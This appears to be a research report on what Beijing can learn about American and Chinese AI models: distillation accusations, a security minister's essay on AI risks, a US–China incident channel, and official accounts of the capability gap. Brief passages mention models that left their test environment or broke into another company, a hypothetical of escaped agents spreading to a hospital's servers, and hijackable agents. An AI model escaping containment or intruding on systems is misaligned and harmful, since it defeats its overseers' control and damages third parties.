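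In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to a Straits Times headline, China has called American accusations of AI theft "groundless".

Outsiders have only Anthropic's summary of the account records. The company also wants tighter limits on chip sales to China, so it has an interest in how the events are described. A large number of requests does not prove that anyone trained a model on the answers, since developers also query rival products to compare them. But an ordinary comparison would not seem to need thousands of false accounts, and China's blanket denial does not explain them.

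Beijing is better placed than Washington to find out what happened next, because its inspectors can ask the three companies where their training data came from. There is no public sign that they have asked, and the government might not welcome the answer.

If the accusation is true, engineers at the three companies have seen a great deal of Claude's behaviour. But they would mostly have collected examples of good programming and reasoning, and had little reason to look for dangerous capabilities or tell officials about them. Each accusation gives American companies another reason to check accounts more strictly, which shuts out Chinese safety researchers too.

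### Chen Yixin's six risks

The clearest public statement of what the intelligence service thinks about foreign AI is an essay that Chen published on 13 September 2026 in *China Cyberspace* (中国网信), CAC's magazine. The finance portal 金融界 reproduces its six risks:

- **Political security.** Hostile forces use fake videos, generated text and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict cheaply. More than 500 million people in China had used AI products by June.
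- **Cyberattacks.** AI speeds up the discovery of flaws and the writing of malicious software.
- **Espionage and leaks.** Foreign agencies use AI to collect data, Chinese users feed sensitive material to foreign products, and agents such as OpenClaw can be hijacked.
- **Unequal development.** Some countries use export controls, blacklists, industry standards and closed models to hold others back.
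- **Social governance.** Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and automated decisions make it hard to say who is responsible, while the law lags behind.
- **War.** AI has moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, as in the American and Israeli conflict with Iran.

Under the second heading, Chen names Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as landmarks. He writes that cybersecurity has entered a stage in which AI fights AI, and that some countries and organisations can now find flaws on an industrial scale, link them into a route of attack and complete complex hacking tasks. He says this seriously endangers China's critical information infrastructure.

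Martin notes that Chen does not claim anyone had used either model against China. There may have been no such attack, the ministry may have missed it, or the ministry may have preferred not to reveal what it had detected. The essay does not show which explanation is correct. Chen also does not discuss China's own offensive operations.

None of the six risks is an AI system escaping human control, although CAC's national safety framework featured that risk prominently the following day. An intelligence service naturally looks for an enemy behind each danger, and there is no enemy behind a model that escapes by accident. Political content comes first on the list, as it does in the filing rules.

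Chen had written for the same magazine before. *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats* (Jiang, 2025) reports that in September 2025 he called other countries' efforts to hold back China's technology industry the greatest external risk to its cybersecurity. Liu's *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure* describes another essay, in which he already warned of AI-driven "cognitive warfare" but considered online rumours the most common hazard. In the 2026 essay he repeats these themes and also names two products, which suggests that the ministry had started to follow individual foreign models closely enough to single some out.

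Chen also called for China to speed up work on a system for preventing and controlling AI risks, according to the translation in Cowhig's *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026). China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen wants the system to include closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews, more research on where AI is heading, and a supervision platform that monitors risks and gives early warning. He also wants specific laws covering AI research and development as well as its use. Such laws could reach models that a company keeps in-house, which the filing rules exempt.

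Chen's request for a new platform to produce warnings suggests that his ministry isn't getting satisfactory ones from CAC, MIIT and the testing institutes. He may also want a larger role for the ministry.

### Where Chen could have got his information

Chen does not name his sources for the two models, so what follows is inference from what was public before his essay appeared.

Chen could have relied on published material alone. Anthropic had described Mythos in April, the Chinese press had repeated the description within weeks, and a senior member of the think tank affiliated with the MSS had written about it in June. On 23 June Axios reported that OpenAI had made GPT-5.5-Cyber more capable and more permissive, and that it outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. That could explain why Chen put the two models side by side. The American networking company Cisco also published guidance in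 Chinese that named both models and drew on its own work with them.

China's security industry is another likely source. Global Times covered a conference on 24 June where Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, said that without a new response China would face a second period of "one-way transparency", in which others could see the flaws in Chinese systems before the Chinese did. Zhou wanted China to have its own Mythos. At the same conference, Chinese security firms, software makers and infrastructure operators launched a joint defence plan called Rock Shield, which the newspaper compared to Project Glasswing. One speaker, Zhao Zhiguo, was a former chief engineer of the industry ministry, so officials could easily have heard about the discussion. Zhou sells security products and benefits when officials are worried, but Chen has a very similar concern about infrastructure.

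The ministry might also have gathered information secretly, by recruiting an employee at a partner company, intercepting messages or using a model through somebody else's account. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and computing systems. The verdict did not establish that the Chinese government had received the stolen files. Such files would help somebody build a data centre, but they would not reveal what an unreleased model could do.

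Chen's sentence on the models contains only details already in public accounts, so a diligent reader could have written it without secret information. This is only weak evidence against a secret source, because a minister would be unlikely to reveal one in a magazine.

### What Washington might tell Beijing

Talks between governments could supply facts that companies do not publish. On 20 September 2026, in Manhattan, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the discussion did not cover chip export controls. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive, and said they were part of trade consultations.

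Within a week, the two governments had agreed at a summit in Washington to a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical except that the American one uses the term "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the leaders also agreed to a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

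If agents from an American laboratory escaped and spread to a Chinese hospital's servers, the hospital could describe the damage within hours under Chinese reporting rules, but it might not know the cause. From a prompt American alert, defenders could learn which model was involved, how the agents spread and how to stop them. This would help them far more than a polished report two months later.

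However, the alert would be useful only if the developer told Washington, Washington decided that warning Beijing was worth exposing an American weakness, and the message reached a Chinese body able to act on it. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither the staffing of the channel nor the response to an alert had been made public. The choice of recipient matters because China divides responsibility for AI among different bodies, and an alert about a misbehaving model might mean little to a trade official.

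Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could help Chinese regulators, who have few people able to run such tests. A good method for detecting when a model recognises that it is being tested would work on DeepSeek's models as well as on OpenAI's. But Beijing could learn such methods without seeing the test results for any unreleased foreign model.

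Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They were warm towards each other, but disputes over AI chips and export controls remained (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). That promise concerns conduct and gives neither side any information about the other's models.

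Rivalry limits how much either side will share. Trump said in September that the United States was leading China in AI and that he wanted to keep that lead. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that the two countries were developing a more realistic and shared understanding of the risks, but that China worried about "security" becoming a tool to restrict its technology. Chinese officials who share that worry may read an American warning as an argument for more export controls.

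Scientific reports are a quieter way of sharing information. The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, has an advisory panel of experts nominated by governments, including China's. Andrew Yao, whose reputation also adds credibility to CnAISDA, was a senior adviser to the first edition. The report summarises published research, so taking part does not give China any company's secrets. It does let Chinese scientists debate with foreign colleagues which findings are reliable, which can be hard to judge from a translated paper.

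### Do American companies tell Beijing more than Chinese ones publish?

By September 2026, American companies had published more than Chinese developers about cyberattacks and accidents. Anthropic had described how Mythos found flaws and turned them into attacks, and OpenAI had disclosed that its models broke into another company. Chinese developers had published safety results for only a few percent of their releases.

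However, American companies may have had more to disclose because their models were better at hacking. Chinese developers also often publish their models' weights, which lets laboratories test the models themselves and depend much less on the developers' reports. DeepSeek has since also narrowed the gap in documentation by commissioning Concordia AI's November 2026 assessment.

American companies publish more than Chinese companies about certain severe risks, above all cyberattacks and models escaping. Beijing does not necessarily know more about American models overall, since officials can question Chinese companies in private and obtain many of their models. The American documents may be most useful as a source of questions for Chinese companies. For example, an official who has read how OpenAI's models left their test environment can ask Alibaba whether its models have ever done the same.

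### Chinese and foreign developers side by side

The table compares what Beijing can see of Chinese developers with what it can see of foreign ones. How much it sees of Chinese developers depends largely on whether officials use their powers.

| | Chinese developers | Foreign developers | Clearer view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Many leading models are free to download | Some are, such as Meta's Llama; those of Claude, GPT and Gemini are secret | Chinese |
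| Compute | Data-centre bills and export registrations could reveal it; no sign of routine collection | Estimates from company accounts, building work and chip sales | Chinese in principle, uncertain in practice |
| Pre-release tests | Filing assessments on 31 risks; few published results on severe ones | System cards and risk reports, with details of the companies' choosing | Chinese for political content, foreign for some severe risks |
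| Incidents | Compulsory reports of serious damage; harmless near misses exempt | Company disclosures, evaluators and the press; an alert channel agreed in September 2026 | Chinese for damage, often foreign for near misses |
| Unreleased models | Officials can question a company if they know what to ask about | Announcements, leaks and possibly espionage | Chinese in principle, uncertain in practice |

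## How officials and state media described the US–China gap before DeepSeek-R1

Chinese officials had an incomplete view of both countries' models, and before 2025 they seldom tried to measure the capability gap between the best American model and the best Chinese one. They mostly compared things that are easier to count, such as papers, patents and companies, so their conclusions depended a good deal on who was speaking and what they had counted.

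| Speakers | What they usually compared | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders and ministers | National strength as a whole; after ChatGPT, chatbots | China is strong but has work to do; no number of years |
| State institutes | Papers, patents, talent, companies, number of models | China second, far ahead of third place |
| Party media | The institutes' rankings; Chinese models with one another | Fast progress |
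| Scholars and company heads | Algorithms, chips, talent, the best models | A wide gap, in one case at least two years |

The groups overlap. The two scholars who lectured China's legislators on AI in 2018 and 2024 worked for the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body, but spoke more bluntly than ministers.

### The 2017 plan and an early warning about hype

In July 2017 the State Council published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the State Council ranked China second in the world for papers and patents and counted it among the leaders in speech and image recognition, but admitted that it lagged developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms, high-end chips and talent. It gave no figure for the gap, but it wanted China to match the most advanced countries by 2020 and lead the world in some technologies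 by 2025.

China's ambition in AI attracted more attention than its admission that it trailed the United States. New America's early 2018 essay *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* dismissed numerous "unfounded reports" that China had already overtaken the United States.

Later that year the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, heard a sober account from Tan Tieniu, deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Tan (2018), in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, called the situation heartening but warned that "the gap is not small". He gave these figures, among others:

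| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies, counted by CAICT and the consultancy Gartner | 2,039 | 1,040 |
| High-quality papers on frontier subjects | 1,325 | 248 |
| Authors of papers on those subjects | 4,804 | 2,267 |
| AI professionals on LinkedIn, early 2017 | Over 850,000 | Over 50,000 |

China had half as many companies as the United States but less than a fifth as many high-quality papers. It published more AI papers than any other country, yet ranked 34th for how often other researchers cited them, after adjusting for field. The LinkedIn figures surely exaggerate the gap, because relatively few Chinese engineers used the site.

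Tan also saw signs of a bubble. After Google's AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, local governments and investors had rushed into AI, and some organisations had overhyped it to gain "improper benefits".

### A close second in the national index

The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China (ISTIC), which collects foreign research for the science ministry, also ranks countries. With Peking University, it compiles an index of AI innovation in 46 of them. China came third in 2019 and passed South Korea to take second place in 2020, Yicai Global reported. The press gave scores for three of the editions published before DeepSeek-R1:

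| Edition | Published | United States | China | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | July 2021 | 66.31 | 50.60 | 15.71 |
| 2021 | September 2022 | 59.42 | 50.14 | 9.28 |
| 2023 | July 2024 | 74.7 | 52.7 | 22.0 |

Shanghai Daily's *China close behind US in Global AI Innovation Index* (2021) gives the first pair of US and Chinese scores. In the next edition, China joined the United States in the top tier, which the head of ISTIC's research team attributed to the steady improvement of Chinese AI, according to Yicai Global. But China's score had slipped by about half a point, and the gap narrowed only because the American score fell by almost seven. ISTIC may have changed its scale between editions, in which case neither the lower scores nor the narrower gap means much.

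By the 2023 edition the gap had more than doubled. *China Is No. 2 for Global AI Innovation for Fourth Straight Year* (Liu, 2024) reports that ISTIC nevertheless found the gap in high-level talent was closing. In the following edition, the overall gap was 19.96 points, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

The index measures a country's whole AI sector. Chinascope's *China's State Think Tank* (2022) lists the strengths that ISTIC saw in China in the 2021 edition, including open-source projects, papers, patents, 880 AI companies and 188 of the world's 500 leading supercomputing centres. Chinascope's headline describes China as "leading the world", which is a stronger claim than the ranking supports. ISTIC's count of AI companies is lower than the 1,040 that CAICT had found three years earlier, evidently because the two institutes defined an AI company differently.

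The quality of a country's best models may have little effect on such a ranking. Suppose an index gives equal weight to papers, patents, companies, supercomputers and the quality of the best model, and scores each as a percentage of the world leader's. A country scoring 100, 100, 50, 100 and 30 averages 76. If a foreign breakthrough cuts its model score from 30 to 20, its average falls only to 74. Engineers at its leading laboratory might feel they had lost a year or more, while the country remained a close second in the index.

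Figures on papers and patents can also mislead, even as measures of research. The Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, summarising Stanford University's AI Index, reported that China had passed the United States in citations of journal articles in 2020. But AI researchers often publish their most important work at conferences, and American conference papers had been cited far more than Chinese ones throughout the previous decade. China's large stock of face recognition patents was not much help in building a chatbot. Chinese patenting in language processing took off only after 2020, according to SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, a brief from a Stanford centre that studies the Chinese economy.

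China looked much weaker when measured by its number of leading scientists. In January 2022, Zhipu AI's *2022年全球最具影响力人工智能学者（AI 2000）分析报告* (2022), prepared with a research centre of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, gave the United States 1,146 places on a list of the most influential AI scholars, which was 57.3 percent of the total and five times China's share. Eight months later, ISTIC moved China into the top tier.

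### ChatGPT and the science minister

Until late 2022, many in the party thought China had largely caught up with the United States in key areas of AI, or even passed it, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). Chinese companies dominated the world market for face recognition, which seemed to support this view. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT that November showed that China had fallen behind in a kind of AI that its officials had paid much less attention to.

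On 5 March 2023 Science Minister Wang Zhigang said China had done a lot of planning and research in AI chatbots but might still have much to do to match OpenAI's results, according to Global Times' *China has done a lot of planning, research in AI chatbots* (2023). Football is all dribbling and shooting, he added, but "it is not easy to be as good as Messi". He credited ChatGPT's success to its combination of data, computing power and algorithms, CCTV+'s *China to expand AI application scenarios to serve social, economic development* (2023) reported. Asked when China might catch up, Wang gave no date and said the country would have to "wait and see", according to South China Morning Post's *China's 'two sessions' 2023* (2023).

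Wang's ministry oversees ISTIC, which had reported a narrowing gap six months earlier. Both statements can be true, because ISTIC's company figures dated from September 2021 and Wang was talking about one product. But an official who had read only the index would have had little warning of ChatGPT.

ISTIC soon began to count models too. In May 2023 it reported that China had released at least 79 with more than a billion parameters each. *法媒:人工智能大模型,中国3年发布79个*, a French article by 塔兹鲁特 that Global Times translated, gives the yearly figures. The United States led 11 to 2 in 2020, the two countries tied at 30 in 2021, and the United States led 37 to 28 in 2022. China led in the first five months of 2023 with 19.

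OpenAI released GPT-4 in those months, and it counted as one model. The threshold was also low, since OpenAI's GPT-3 already had 175 billion parameters in 2020. Despite the count, the Chinese press article *China making headway in large-scale AI models* (Cheng, 2023) cites industry experts who thought China still had to narrow the gap.

A few people gave the lag in years. In April 2023 Li Tao, founder of the app company APUS, rejected the idea that China was two months behind and said the gap was at least two years.

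Party media preferred comparisons in which China did well. In July 2023 China Daily's *Event showcases nation's leading role, breakthroughs in artificial intelligence* (2023) presented China's second place in ISTIC's index as "proof" of remarkable progress. A few paragraphs later, ISTIC's director, Zhao Zhiyun, said that China had risen in the rankings for talent, education and patents but still trailed the United States in most other indicators. The next month Xinhua Institute, a research arm of the state news agency, published *人工智能大模型体验报告2.0* (2023), based on 500 test questions. Its summary reports marked progress by Chinese models since June and praises products from iFlytek, Baidu, SenseTime and Zhipu. The report compared the models with people who had a higher education, which is a sensible way to judge whether a chatbot is useful in an office but does not measure the gap with GPT-4.

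Officials could also get fuller analysis written for them. In October 2023, the China Center for Information Industry Development, an MIIT think tank, devoted an issue of a research series to large models in China and abroad. In the foreword, the head of the institute responsible for the issue hoped it would help higher-level departments make decisions.

### Chip controls, Sora and Sun Ninghui's lecture

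In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, the United States restricted sales to China of the advanced chips used to train large models. The controls let Chinese officials and state media explain the gap without faulting Chinese researchers. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, describes the emphasis on self-reliance in AI as fairly recent, since earlier official documents still called for international cooperation. But in 2018 Tan was already urging legislators to build an "independent and controllable" AI ecosystem, because an American ban had just crippled the telecoms company ZTE.

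The most pessimistic official lecture was the computer scientist Sun Ninghui's address to the same legislative committee on 26 April 2024, nine months before DeepSeek released R1. In Geopolitechs' translation, Sun said that the United States had long led in core AI capabilities while China was in "tracking mode". He said China trailed in high-end talent, basic algorithms, large models, training data and computing power, and he expected the gap to last a long time.

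Sun's examples of large models included text-to-video models. Sun was probably thinking of Sora, which OpenAI had shown two months earlier. Sora seems to have added one more weakness to the list without changing the overall assessment of the gap.

Sun was more exact about chips. American rules kept Nvidia's A100, H100 and B200 out of China, and domestic chips and manufacturing processes were two to three generations behind. If a generation lasts about two years, that is a lag of four to six years. Chinese models were not necessarily as far behind. The Carnegie Endowment judges that the 2022 controls ultimately had only a modest effect, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied. Nobody knew this in late 2022, when the controls looked like a threat to the industry's existence.

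Sun also blamed a lack of funding, a shortage of developers and tools, and Chinese companies that built incompatible systems. Sun did not include China's own censorship among the lecture's four "dilemmas", although the South China Morning Post had named it, along with chip restrictions, as an obstacle to a Chinese ChatGPT. Sun treated political errors in chatbots' answers as a reason for more monitoring.

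The legislature published the full text of the lecture on its website, but Chinese media gave it little coverage, according to The Diplomat's *Chinese Leadership's In-House Lecture Offers Valuable Insights into China's AI Strategy* (2024). Newspaper readers that summer were much more likely to learn that China had come second for the fourth year running.

### Why speakers exaggerated in both directions

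Good news about AI raised morale, attracted investors and reflected well on the officials in charge. The science ministry had led work on the 2017 plan, whose first deadline was 2020. That same year, the ministry's own institute, ISTIC, moved China up to second place in its index. There is no evidence that anyone adjusted the index for these reasons, and ISTIC never ranked China first. It also reported a widening gap in 2024, when Zhao said that China needed to improve its original innovation and its use of data. Such admissions are more credible than the praise, because the institute had little to gain from them.

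Arguing for more funding, by contrast, gave people a reason to stress the gap. Tan wanted a new centre for basic research, and Sun, an expert on computer architecture, wanted substantial investment in computing. Ding Kuiling, the president of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, told Yicai in July 2024 that China urgently needed more fundamental innovation and leaders to drive it. His university had just founded an AI institute and was about to start a degree course. Wang made his remarks on ChatGPT in an interview largely about basic research, two weeks after the Politburo held a study session on the subject, according to Science and Technology Daily's *直面基础研究难点、用梅西解释ChatGPT……科技部部长王志刚回应热点* (2023).

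The warnings may still be true. People who work on chips know best what is wrong with them, though they will also be the ones spending the money. Some researchers saw frankness as a duty. Zhejiang University's *2021全球人工智能领域评价分析报告* (2021), a yearly comparison of countries, opens with a classical maxim that people who know their shortcomings can examine themselves and grow stronger.

The gap mattered for regulation too. The Carnegie Endowment argues that Chinese leaders tighten control over technology when they feel strong and favour growth when they feel vulnerable. If so, a company that wanted lighter rules had a reason to stress how far behind China was, even though it also had to tell customers and investors that it had nearly caught up. Baidu was in this position in spring 2023, when it was promoting its new chatbot, Ernie Bot, and quietly lobbying to soften CAC's draft rules on generative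 AI.

By the end of 2024, the pessimists had some support from abroad. Stanford HAI's *US Ahead In AI Innovation, Easily Surpassing China In Stanford's New Ranking* found that the American lead was widening, as ISTIC had found in July. But both rankings combined many indicators, so neither was well suited to showing how soon a single Chinese laboratory might catch up.

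## How accounts of the gap changed after DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. Within a week, its app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States, and Nvidia had lost more than $600 billion in market value, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Before R1, Chinese accounts of the capability gap had mostly relied on counts of papers, patents and companies. R1 made it possible to compare a Chinese model with an American one, OpenAI's o1.

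| Speakers | First weeks after R1 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders and ministers | Premier Li Qiang hears DeepSeek's founder at a symposium (20 January 2025) | Weak in basic theory and core technologies (Xi, April 2025); short of chips (Li Qiang, July 2025) |
| State institutes | Gap between models down by nearly 75 percent since late 2023 (January 2025) | DeepSeek breaks the monopoly on high-end computing power (early 2025) |
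| Party and state media | R1 on par with OpenAI's o1 at a fraction of the cost (February 2025) | Gap between models has "largely disappeared" (2026) |
| Scholars and company heads | High-end chips are the main problem (DeepSeek's founder, January 2025) | DeepSeek is 12 to 18 months behind (the same founder, July 2026) |

### Two stories about chips

Xinhua's first long explainer, on 31 January, was fairly careful. Xinhua (2025) attributed to DeepSeek the claim that R1 was comparable to OpenAI's leading models "at a fraction of the cash and computing power". It gave the cost of training V3, an earlier DeepSeek model, as $5.57 million, and quoted Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who had marvelled that 2,048 chips and two months were enough. It did not mention a chip shortage. Three weeks later, another Xinhua report stated without attribution that R1 performed "on par with OpenAI-o1".

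Global Times became more combative over the same weeks. Its late January coverage stressed that China and the United States could cooperate on governing AI, according to Asia Business Daily's *Humble about 'DeepSeek' Success in China?*. Its 5 February editorial, *DeepSeek proves 'small yard, high fence' cannot hinder innovation* (2025), argued that American chip controls had backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to do more with less. In the overseas edition of People's Daily, the Fudan University scholar Yao Xu credited DeepSeek with breaking "the logic of computing power monopoly" (*How China Propels Global AI Innovation*, 2025). Science and Technology Daily said the company's success proved China's "leading role" in making AI widely available (Yu, *Open Source Propels Global AI Innovation*, 2025).

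Radio Free Asia (2025) cited a newspaper that quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying the company's main problem was a shortage of high-end chips, not cash. The same report put Liang's stockpile at more than 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, bought before the United States banned their export to China, while the consultant Dylan Patel thought the figure was closer to 50,000. RUSI's *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* adds that DeepSeek trained its models on H800 chips obtained before the controls of October 2023 covered them. R1 therefore showed what good engineers could do with American chips they already had, but it was poor evidence for the Global Times editorial's implication that they could manage without those chips.

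The cost figure misled readers too. It covers only one training run, but a laboratory also pays for failed experiments and smaller trial models. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimate that the final run may account for a fifth or less of the computing in such a programme. If that holds for V3, computing cost at least $28 million in total, which is five times the headline figure but still cheap by American standards.

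Some official papers were cautious. On 21 February China Daily carried a comment from Economic Daily, *DeepSeek a breakthrough but bottlenecks remain* (2025), which warned that original innovation in China "still has a long way to go". It complained that good data and trained annotators were scarce, and that research, capital and talent did not flow freely to the companies building models. In *DeepSeek shrugs at Sputnik metaphor*, Zhou (2025) asked the chatbot itself, which answered that China had gone from "follower" to "parallel runner" and cautioned against too much praise. A state newspaper's decision to print this answer suggests that editors were wary of boasting, though the answer itself is not evidence about the gap.

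### Three quarters of an unknown distance

The China Industrial Internet Research Institute, which belongs to MIIT, produced the nearest thing to an official measurement. It found that the gap in ability between Chinese and foreign models had shrunk by nearly 75 percent between the last quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2025. Yuyuan Tantian's *为何DeepSeek引发美国恐慌* (2025) used the figure in late January to argue that DeepSeek was not a fluke, because Chinese models in general had been catching up.

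The post gave the percentage but not the scores behind it or the tests the institute had used. The percentage would be the same whether Chinese models had gone from trailing by 20 points in late 2023 to trailing by five, or from 60 to 15. The figure was still an improvement on the older indices because it compared models with models. The post also put Chinese investment in AI at $5.5 billion, compared with $64.1 billion in the United States, and presented the difference as room for growth.

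Scholars at state institutes drew broader conclusions. In *Thoughts on AI innovation and open source development* (2025), Wu Yanjun of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Software wrote that DeepSeek had matched OpenAI and broken a blockade on high-end computing power. *开源大模型DeepSeek实现三个“首次”*, a research brief posted on a commerce ministry website on 1 April 2025, credited the company with opening a "second path" for large models and urged officials to promote wider use of open-source AI. The computer scientist Li Guojie went furthest, writing in *DeepSeek引发的AI发展路径思考* (2025) that Chinese technology companies had changed from "chasers" into "rule rewriters" and that a lead in making chips no longer guaranteed dominance in AI.

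Nine months earlier, Sun Ninghui had told the national legislature that China was in "tracking mode" and would stay there for a long time. DeepSeek had since persuaded many people that the gap in chips mattered less, although it had not closed that gap.

### The leadership keeps to the older view

Liang had direct access to the government from the start. On the day R1 came out, he went to Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound, for Premier Li Qiang's symposium on the government's annual work report. *Behind China's rising AI startup DeepSeek* (Zhao 2025) shows him speaking there, and according to Geopolitechs, no other company that builds language models sent anyone.

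Leaders' public statements that year were closer to Liang's view than to the editorials. According to Xinhua's summary of the Politburo's April study session, Xi praised a "comprehensive and systematic leap" in China's AI strength, then told his colleagues to "face disparities head-on" and to concentrate on high-end chips and basic software. The Chinese text in the bilingual version by 解 and colleagues also includes an admission of weak points in basic theory and key core technologies. CSET's English translation lacks that sentence, so a foreign reader could easily think the passage was more triumphant than it was.

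Three months later, Premier Li Qiang told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that an "insufficient supply of computing power and chips" was a bottleneck, according to Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security*. DW reported that he also mentioned restrictions on the exchange of talent. Both complaints served a diplomatic purpose, since Li was criticising technological monopolies. But he would be unlikely to complain about chip supply if he believed that DeepSeek had made chips unimportant.

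### Ahead in open weights, level in everything?

By the end of 2025, Chinese media were citing open-source downloads as a measure on which China led. In a review of the year on Huanqiu, the Chinese site of Global Times, 宋 wrote that Chinese open-source models had overtaken their rivals in worldwide downloads for the first time, and described China as moving from "chaser" to "definer". 宋 also acknowledged that Chinese hardware was a generation behind.

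In January 2026, eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported that Chinese technology leaders were playing down hopes of overtaking the United States, and cited the shortage of computing power. State media were more confident, claiming in the first half of the year that the gap between Chinese and American models had "largely disappeared", according to Zheng's *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence* (2026). Several experts Zheng consulted broadly agreed, citing benchmark results for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.

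Americans, like the Chinese press, exaggerated Chinese progress that summer. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, called GLM-5.2 "as good as the currently available models from OpenAI and Anthropic", although weeks earlier he had put the American lead at six to nine months (The Next Web (2026)). After Kimi K3 appeared on 16 July, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that the model had "all but erased" the lead, and noted that it had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see).

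Anthropic's Mythos suggested a wider gap, but Chinese officials and security companies mostly discussed it as a danger to China's networks, as Chen Yixin's essay did. They seldom used it to measure how far China was behind, though the founder of 360 came close by calling for a Chinese Mythos. In June 2026 Anthropic temporarily suspended access to Mythos and Fable worldwide after the Trump administration imposed export controls on them. Chang (2026) wrote in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* that this underscored the depth of the divide. Chang's newspaper, the South China Morning Post, belongs to Alibaba, which sells its own trillion-parameter models.

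### How CAISI turns test scores into odds

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's testing body, has tested one leading Chinese model after another since 2025. Its method borrows from school examinations. It treats models as pupils and tasks as exam questions, then estimates an ability score for every model and a difficulty score for every task from the pattern of right and wrong answers. If a model has ability A and a task has difficulty D, both in points, the model's chance of success is

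1 / (1 + 10^((D − A)/400)).

When A equals D, the chance of success is one half. Each additional 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten.

CAISI (2026) rated DeepSeek's V4 Pro on this scale in the spring. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times V4 Pro's, since 10^(460/400) is about 14. GPT-5.5 should have a 93 percent chance of solving a task that V4 Pro has a 50 percent chance of solving, and about a 60 percent chance on a harder task where V4 Pro's chance is 10 percent.

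CAISI also measured the gap in time, finding that V4 Pro did about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. DeepSeek's report had put V4 Pro level with models only two months old. CAISI reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores to check that it had set the model up properly, so the disagreement comes mainly from the choice of tests. DeepSeek had chosen tests on which V4 Pro did well, while CAISI fixed its list in advance and included private tests whose questions no developer could have trained on.

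### GLM-5.2, subject by subject

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at that time. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a gap of about six months. In cyberattacks, it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a gap of about four months.

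| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn known browser flaws into attacks | 21.4% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve hard hacking puzzles | 39.3% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| PortBench (private) | Rewrite a program in another language | 41.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| FrontierScience | Answer science olympiad questions | 74.5% | 79.0% | 83.0% |
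| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solve school competition mathematics | 98.6% | 100% | 99.5% |

The gap has "largely disappeared" on some tests but not others. Almost no gap remains in mathematics and graduate-level science, partly because these tests have become too easy to distinguish the best models. On the hacking tests and the private programming test, the American models score between one and a half and nearly three times as high as the Chinese models. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but on PortBench it scored well below even Opus 4.6.

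A four-month lag is compatible with a score of 21 percent against Mythos's 57 percent because American models improved so much at hacking in the spring of 2026. When the leading country speeds up, the difference in ability grows even if the other country stays the same number of months behind. Officials who hear only "a few months" may badly underestimate what the other side's newest model can do.

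### A rival government's ruler

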